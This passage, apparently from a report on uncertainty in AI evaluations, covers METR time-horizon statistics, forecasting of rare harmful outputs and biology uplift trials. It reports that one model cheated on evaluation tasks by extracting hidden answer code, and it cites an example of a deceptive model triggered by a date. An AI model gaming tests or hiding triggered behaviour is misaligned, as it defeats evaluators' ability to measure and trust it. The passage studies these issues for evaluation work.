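The interval comes from a three-level bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Repeated attempts at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

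The resulting intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note that METR published, one of the measure's main authors insisted that readers take those limits seriously, and had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### How one-minute tasks lengthen a 12-hour horizon

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure. A regularisation term, which penalised large values of β, made every curve too shallow. Removing the term cut the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

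METR then published an analysis of how other choices would change the result. In one test, it altered Opus 4.6's data so that every run on a task under 15 minutes succeeded. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the logistic curve predicts success rates close to 100% on very short tasks. Suppose an AI model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one-minute tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% success gives that result a probability of 1%, and a curve that predicts 98% gives it 17%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower. Because the curve has only two parameters, it becomes shallower for long tasks too.

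| Length of task | Predicted success, real data | Predicted success, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

These predictions use slopes of 0.6 and 0.95, calculated from the published horizons. The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours, where Opus 4.6 still succeeds more often than not, so the steeper curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would show which curve is right for tasks that long, but the suite has none. Only Opus 4.6, the AI model closest to the end of the suite, had a large drop in this test.

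The 80% horizon moved the other way, from about 70 minutes to over two hours. It is calculated from the same h and β, so it is not a separate measurement. An AI model that improves only on the hardest tasks can get a shallower curve and a lower 80% horizon. Horizons at much higher success rates can't currently be measured. The METR author estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The figure of 300 matches the rule of three.

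METR also fitted eleven alternatives to its curve. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 vary by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes, while the headline figure of 12 hours came from a curve that predicted those results less well.

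Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Across 26 AI models, their curves predicted held-out results better than the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For some AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's own alternative estimates for recent models generally fell inside its intervals, but largely because those intervals are so wide.

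The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other AI models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never had. Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

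### Noise in the human times

The statistical model treats every human time as exact, even though METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were too high, so a task recorded as 20 hours may really take 12. This tends to inflate the estimated horizons of the strongest AI models.

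METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The more elaborate method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to see what noise does, then reasons backwards:

1. Multiply the recorded times by random errors, with a variance λ times that of the errors already in them.
2. Do this 200 times for each of several values of λ, and refit the horizon each time.
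3. Fit the formula: horizon with added noise = original horizon × e^(cλ).
4. Set λ = −1, which stands for taking the existing noise away, to get original horizon × e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6 this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The formula implies that doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 56% on average, but in individual simulations the increase ranged from 0 to 150%. Step 4 also extrapolates to a region where no data can exist. METR therefore treats the result as a rough indication and cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. With only private tasks and the common slope, the corrected figure is 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

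Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR ignores unsuccessful human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

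Such an error could easily go unnoticed among the long tasks. A statistician who works with METR estimated that humans have been successfully timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

### Beyond the last long task

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite are at least 16 hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

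The bootstrap shows part of this problem. If the five longest tasks came from five different families, about 6% of the resamples would contain at most one of them. In those resamples, almost no data constrain the right-hand end of the curve, and the fitted horizon can be very large. This is one reason the upper limits are so far from the estimates. But the bootstrap can only resample tasks that METR has built, so even a limit of 55 hours depends on extrapolating the curve past 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks need not follow the same curve.

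OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a problem that no interval covered. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
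|---|---|---|
| Count as unsuccessful (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard method estimates how often the AI model completes a task by the rules. This can understate its ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Excluding those runs assumes that the remaining ones are a fair sample, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

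Each interval covers only sampling error under one scoring rule, so even the widest leaves out uncertainty about the rule itself. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR's later work depends less on the old suite. In September, METR (2026) assessed how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, and tested its capabilities on five tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next capability update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff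 judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks let the suite measure more capable models, but it is harder to measure how long those tasks take people, and tasks that people must score are subject to the scorers' errors.

### Four growth curves and two meanings of 80%

Forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons to predict when AI models will do a month's work or more. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 tested how far the data support this. It gave each task its own difficulty, which varied around the value expected from the time humans take to complete it. The variation was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as difficult for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

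The analyst then fitted four curves for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (a horizon that doubles at a steady rate), two that accelerated and one that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, each with an average squared prediction error of 0.067, so the choice between them is a prior belief that the data barely tested. Their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others were certain to reach it eventually. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, an equal mix of the two accelerating curves gave a mean date of about April 2031, and the straight line gave a date roughly 1.7 years later.

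METR staff replied that results going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. The analyst added those results, and all four curves still fitted about equally well.

They also disagreed about the 80% horizon, which can be defined in two ways. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 points while a hard one can lower it by up to 80.

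For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, against METR's figure of about 15 minutes. The analyst had called METR's figure roughly typical, but accepted that this was wrong after METR staff explained that it is closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy. The statistician working with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the guessed human times for real differences in difficulty. An 80% horizon therefore depends much more on the statistical model than a 50% horizon does, although a risk assessor might prefer it as a measure of reliable capability.

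### Comparing a horizon with a threshold

METR's interval covers chance variation in the tasks and runs, often a factor of two in each direction. It doesn't cover errors from the shape of the curve, the human times or the scoring of cheating, or the difference between the suite and other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even on AI research, then, the 50% horizon would be roughly two or three hours, much shorter than the figures from METR's suite.

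Whether the omissions matter depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model's horizon passes 40 hours, a working week. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Even if a systematic error in the human times multiplied the upper limit by 2.3, that limit would be only about 13 hours. The evaluator can safely say that this model is below the threshold on tasks like METR's.

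For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard interval ends at exactly 40 hours, and the other two estimates are far above that. Many corrections to METR's method would lower a frontier model's horizon, but counting failed human attempts or scoring cheating differently would raise it, so an evaluator should not declare such a model safe based on the downward corrections alone. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so more runs on it cannot show which side of the threshold the model is on. The evaluator should report that the test does not determine this, and give the result under each scoring rule.

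The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the human times. It still depends on the tasks, and the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. A developer can use the trend to plan when it will need longer tasks or stronger safeguards, but not to show that a particular model is below a limit, because a new model may be well above the trend line.

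## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models. Safety tests can similarly have too few queries to reveal rare failures, because a test may contain a few hundred while users send a popular model billions. If a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Evaluators can learn more from the same queries by measuring each one's probability of producing a failure.

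### A probability for every query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query, repeated, can produce 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. It is the failure rate on a task that consists of a single query.

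A test that takes one answer per query can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

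An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate the probability of a harmful answer even if the model never produces it in testing. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Jones and colleagues mostly used this method, measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each topic. This takes little compute but misses every other wording that would do the same harm. Repeated sampling includes those wordings but takes many more runs.

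### Extending a straight line

From a test of m queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries, where n is much larger than m. They assume that both sets come from the same distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in a thousand −1.93, and one half 0.37.
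2. Rank the scores, and estimate for each the share S of all queries that would score higher. The paper doesn't give a formula for this, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from its plots that the i-th highest score gets i/(m+1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
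4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest values in samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type for elicitation scores, but the main evidence for the straight line is that it often fits.

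If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S = 1/n at that score, and the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b. Solving for Q(n):

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

Equation 5 in the paper has log n − b instead, which doesn't follow from the equation before it. Schwarzer and Niekum use the plus sign.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 queries, and the ten most dangerous would produce 1,000, 200, 70, 30, 15, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 failures per million answers. With one answer per query, the chance of seeing any failure from these ten is only 0.13%. The fitted line has a = −3.37 and b = −11.13. For 10,000 deployment queries, Q is −(9.21 − 11.13)/(−3.37) = −0.57, so the forecast failure rate for the worst query is about 17%. With the sign in the printed equation, it would be 99.8%.

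The same line can be used to estimate that about one query in 240,000 will fail more than half the time. If users send 10,000 queries and get one answer to each, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about three in four. Most of that chance comes from queries more dangerous than any in the test.

### How uncertain the forecast is

The highest score has a large influence on the line. Here are the forecasts if only the most dangerous of the ten queries changes:

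| Failures per million answers, top query | Worst of 10,000 queries | Worst of 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 80% |

Chance alone could easily produce changes this large. If the fitted line were exactly right and the other nine queries stayed the same, the top query would have at most 300 failures per million about 15% of the time, and at least 10,000 about 13% of the time.

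Jones and colleagues give no intervals and list them as future work. The bootstrap is a poor choice because no resample can contain a score higher than the observed maximum, and 37% of resamples leave that maximum out. If the tail is straight, an evaluator can use a formula instead. The distances of the top nine scores above the tenth then follow an exponential distribution, and twice their sum, divided by the mean of that distribution, follows a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. In the example, the distances add up to 2.45, so the mean distance is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.59. Extending the tail from the tenth score with these values gives a forecast of 12% for the worst of 10,000 queries, with an interval from 0.9% to 80%. This interval still depends on the tail staying straight far beyond the data.

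### How well the forecasts did

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using two Claude models and their base models, they ran tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of just the top ten.

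| Forecast of the worst query | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. For 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the mean error from 2.15 powers of ten to 1.29.

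The log-normal fit did worse because it mostly describes ordinary queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. It was much worse at estimating how many queries exceed a given elicitation probability, with errors of 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, compared with about 0.8 for the straight-line fit.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Haiku by repeated sampling, counting any answer that contained a key term. The mean error was 0.17 powers of ten. Counting answers this way is closer to what an evaluator wants to measure, and the result is encouraging. But the experiment covered only 10,000 queries and excluded substances for which a query in the test had already worked at least half the time.

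Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They split the forecast error into chance variation, curvature of the tail and kinds of query missing from the test. Chance variation usually makes the forecast too high, because the most extreme of 100 queries is typically rarer than the 1 in 101 that the method assigns to it. Curvature can raise or lower the forecast, and missing a kind of dangerous query lowers it. The method overestimated risk in most of the original experiments, but evaluators can't assume that it will do so elsewhere.

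### Sampling from a model that fails more often

When a failure on a particular query is too rare to observe directly, *importance sampling* can estimate its probability. The evaluator takes samples from an altered version of the model that is more likely to fail, then corrects for the alteration. With k sampled outputs, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum of wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = (probability of output i under the original model)/(its probability under the altered model)

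Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight w corrects for how much more often the altered model produces an output than the original does, so a failure that it produces 2,000 times as often counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the original model's failure rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

Suppose 100 of 500 outputs are failures and each failure has a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time, and matching the precision of this estimate would take more than a million samples.

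Real gains are smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query, excluding queries where none of those samples failed. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. One failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with a rate anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so either method could account for some of the disagreement between the two sets of estimates.

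Making an altered version this way also requires the model's weights, so outside testers often can't use the method on a closed model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* takes a related approach, measuring the failure rate at settings where an altered model fails often and extrapolating back to the original model. The extrapolation assumes a log-linear relation that has been observed only empirically and may not hold in other cases.

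### When a few weights decide the answer

Importance sampling can produce a narrow interval around a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the original model also fails in a second way, which appears in only one in 1,000 of the altered model's outputs and has a weight of 0.5. This adds 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000, to the original model's failure rate, raising the true total from 1 to 6 in 10,000. But 500 samples from the altered model have a 61% chance of including no failures of the second kind. In that case, the evaluator reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000.

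If one example does turn up, the estimate jumps to 11 in 10,000, and a single output accounts for 91% of it. The effective sample size reveals the problem. For the weighted failures it is

(sum of wᵢhᵢ)²/(sum of (wᵢhᵢ)²)

The effective sample size is 100 when the 100 failures have equal weights, and it drops to 1.2 when a failure with a much larger weight is added. An evaluator should report this number and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight.

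Neither check can detect a heavily weighted output that the samples missed. The average weight over all outputs, including harmless ones, should be close to 1, and a much lower average means the altered model rarely produces things the original often does. But the missing failures in the example make up only 0.05% of the original model's outputs, so their absence would barely change the average. Evaluators can do better by repeating the estimate with a differently altered model and by sampling the original directly as far as the budget allows. In the example, 10,000 direct samples would contain about six failures, when the evaluator expected one. Angell and colleagues made this kind of comparison but report no intervals or weight checks for their weighted estimates.

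Judge errors also distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary test, because harmless outputs have large weights. In the example, one false alarm on a typical harmless output would add about 25 in 10,000 to the estimate.

Even a good estimate for one query can be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the failure rates often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most dangerous rewording. They could still predict the worst result on unseen queries from a test set, but they had split the rewordings between the two sets at random, so nearly every unseen query was a variant of one in the test set. Prediction would probably be harder for new topics.

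### Rare inputs and multilevel splitting

Angell and colleagues fix the query and treat the answer as random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead consider random queries to a model that always gives its most likely answer. They ask how to estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property, given the model and a formally specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never find a case. They study this because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

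Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They counted a particular next word as a failure and chose it so that its probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They could calculate the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which is impossible for a frontier model. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the word, did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

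Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this benchmark with *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose each input has a score for how close it comes to a failure. The evaluator finds the score that the top 10% of samples exceed, then generates new samples above that score by copying and varying those top samples. Nine such rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a billion (0.1^9 = 10^−9), though no single round deals with an event rarer than one in ten.

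Wu and Hilton's version varies the activations instead of the text, which avoids a difficult search through possible sentences. But it draws the new activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and where the fit was poor in the tail, some estimates were far too low. The version of importance sampling that searches through inputs often found none that produced the target word, so it gave an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator with a real model can't do.

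In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. They used only prompts and responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts by using a formula to turn random numbers into words, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but they warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

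### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Which method is best depends on how much an underestimate costs. The average error in powers of ten treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura-Saito loss*, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1

This score gives a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. It is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a failure rate of one in a billion and a 10% chance to one in 1,000. Their probability that the next run fails is then about 1 in 10,000, and reporting that figure minimises their expected loss under a proper score. Under mean absolute error in powers of ten, they would instead minimise it by reporting the median,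 one in a billion, which ignores the dangerous possibility.

The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so it can't be used to compare methods that sometimes give zero. Parulekar and Liu modify the loss to keep it finite and add a parameter for how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When the two were penalised about equally, splitting did better than the best activation-based method from Wu and Hilton on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, the activation-based method did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator should set the penalties before comparing methods, because penalties chosen afterwards can favour the method the evaluator already preferred.

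### What these estimates take for granted

Researchers have checked most of these methods only on failure rates they could also measure directly. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Any such forecast assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment. Suppose one deployment query in 5,000 is of a dangerous kind, such as requests in a rare language. A test of 100 queries would miss that kind 98% of the time, but 100,000 deployment queries would include about 20 examples. They would show up as a group far above the fitted line, probably with some obvious feature in common. Developers can look for such groups in a small release before a large one. Deliberately searching for such queries is harder, and AISI lists as an open problem whether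 an AI system contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously.

The forecasts are also based on the assumption that users choose their queries independently of the model's answers. But people who want a harmful answer try again, change the wording and share what works. In the example with 100 queries, the most dangerous query produces a failure once in 1,000 answers on average, so someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If users adapt, the failure rate will rise over weeks even though the model hasn't changed, and failures will concentrate in a few accounts or in near-copies of one prompt. A forecast based on the first week's queries will then be too low for later weeks.

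Extrapolation is also reliable only if the tail keeps its shape. Evaluators can partly check this by fitting the line to a random tenth of their queries and forecasting the highest scores among the rest. If the forecasts are repeatedly too low, the tail is heavier than the line implies or the small samples are missing a dangerous kind of query. Evaluators can also quickly refit the line to the top 20 scores instead of the top ten. A large change in the forecast suggests that the tail follows a curve. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

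None of these checks extends beyond the rarest query in the data. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries arrive. The developer then has to extrapolate by only a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in use, and can stop expanding access when new scores exceed the forecast.

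## Carrying the uncertainty from test results to a probability of harm

Even a perfect forecast of how often a model fails would not tell a developer how much harm to expect. A harmful answer does damage only if someone asks for it with bad intent, acts on it competently and could not have managed as well without it. Risk analysts therefore multiply several factors:

expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

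An AI model can raise any of the four. Most evaluations address the chance of success, but only indirectly, because they measure what the model can do rather than what people achieve with its help.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials measure that help directly by having people attempt the same work with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, using non-pathogenic materials, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off, and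 gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.76, so the trial found no significant difference.

This result does not rule out uplift. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the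 observed rates, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

The trial is more informative about absolute differences. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so mid-2025 models probably did not enable an extra tenth of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks. But a risk model that multiplies a small baseline by an uplift needs the ratio, which nine completions can't pin down. The prior then decides much of the answer, as this calculation with a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio shows:

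| Prior for the ratio (median and 95% range) | Estimate after the trial | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on no effect: 1 (0.1 to 10) | 0.83 | 0.29 to 2.4 |
| Narrow, centred on no effect: 1 (0.5 to 2) | 0.94 | 0.52 to 1.7 |
| Centred on the panel's prediction: 2.25 (1 to 5.1) | 1.6 | 0.83 to 3.2 |

### What pooling the tasks added

Hong and colleagues looked for more information in the individual tasks, where successes were more common. In cell culture, 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Across the five tasks, the ratio of success with AI to success without it ranged from 0.85 for DNA assembly to 1.58 for measuring RNA, and none of the ratios differed significantly from 1 among all participants.

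They then fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, with a separate skill level for each participant. It estimates a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability that AI helps. An evaluator who uses only the nine completions, with a separate uniform prior on each group's rate, would instead get a probability of about 36%.

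The two analyses disagree because the hierarchical model estimates success on each task instead of comparing the nine completions directly. It then simulates participants and calculates how often they complete all three core tasks. The AI group's better results in cell culture and virus production therefore raise the estimate for the full sequence. Partial pooling also pulls the unfavourable result for DNA assembly towards the average of the other tasks.

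Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the tasks are, and the data provide little evidence about this. In cross-validation, the pooled model scored −309.0 and a version with separate effects for each task scored −310.8, a small difference. By comparison, adding a skill level for each participant improved the score by more than 50 points. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative and have published their code. With only five tasks, the prior on how much uplift varies between tasks probably affects the width of the interval. Hong and colleagues also devised the pooled analysis after the trial, so I would treat 1.42 as a plausible estimate that needs confirmation.

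The figure also applies to one task, not a whole workflow. Cubing it for the three core tasks would give 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate for the sequence. Multiplying the ratios is inaccurate because the effect differs between tasks and the same skilled people tend to succeed at several of them.

Like the pooled model, the data on partial progress suggest that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across four tasks. A risk assessor should take this seriously because someone who is further along after eight weeks may eventually finish, and a real attacker would not have to stop then.

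### How quickly the result aged

The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the study ended. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to find out whether the novices had lacked manual skill or good advice (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

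For DNA assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which needs no laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the laboratory work was up to 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

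They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had put all 60 people who requested materials on a workable path, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who were on one, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That calculation is optimistic because the 29 may have been more capable to begin with. The success rate is also uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 59%. Still, theculation shows that a trial's estimate of uplift can become outdated within a year even if its statistics were sound.

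There appears to be no published randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models yet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight computer-based benchmarks, with ten participants from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific backgrounds. Such studies are quicker to repeat than laboratory trials, but they don't test laboratory work. Although the ten novices each answered many questions, the effective sample size for conclusions about other novices is still close to ten.

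### From benchmark scores to annual damage

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published models covering every step from test results to harm for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and its model estimates the expected annual economic damage.

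The calculation has several stages:

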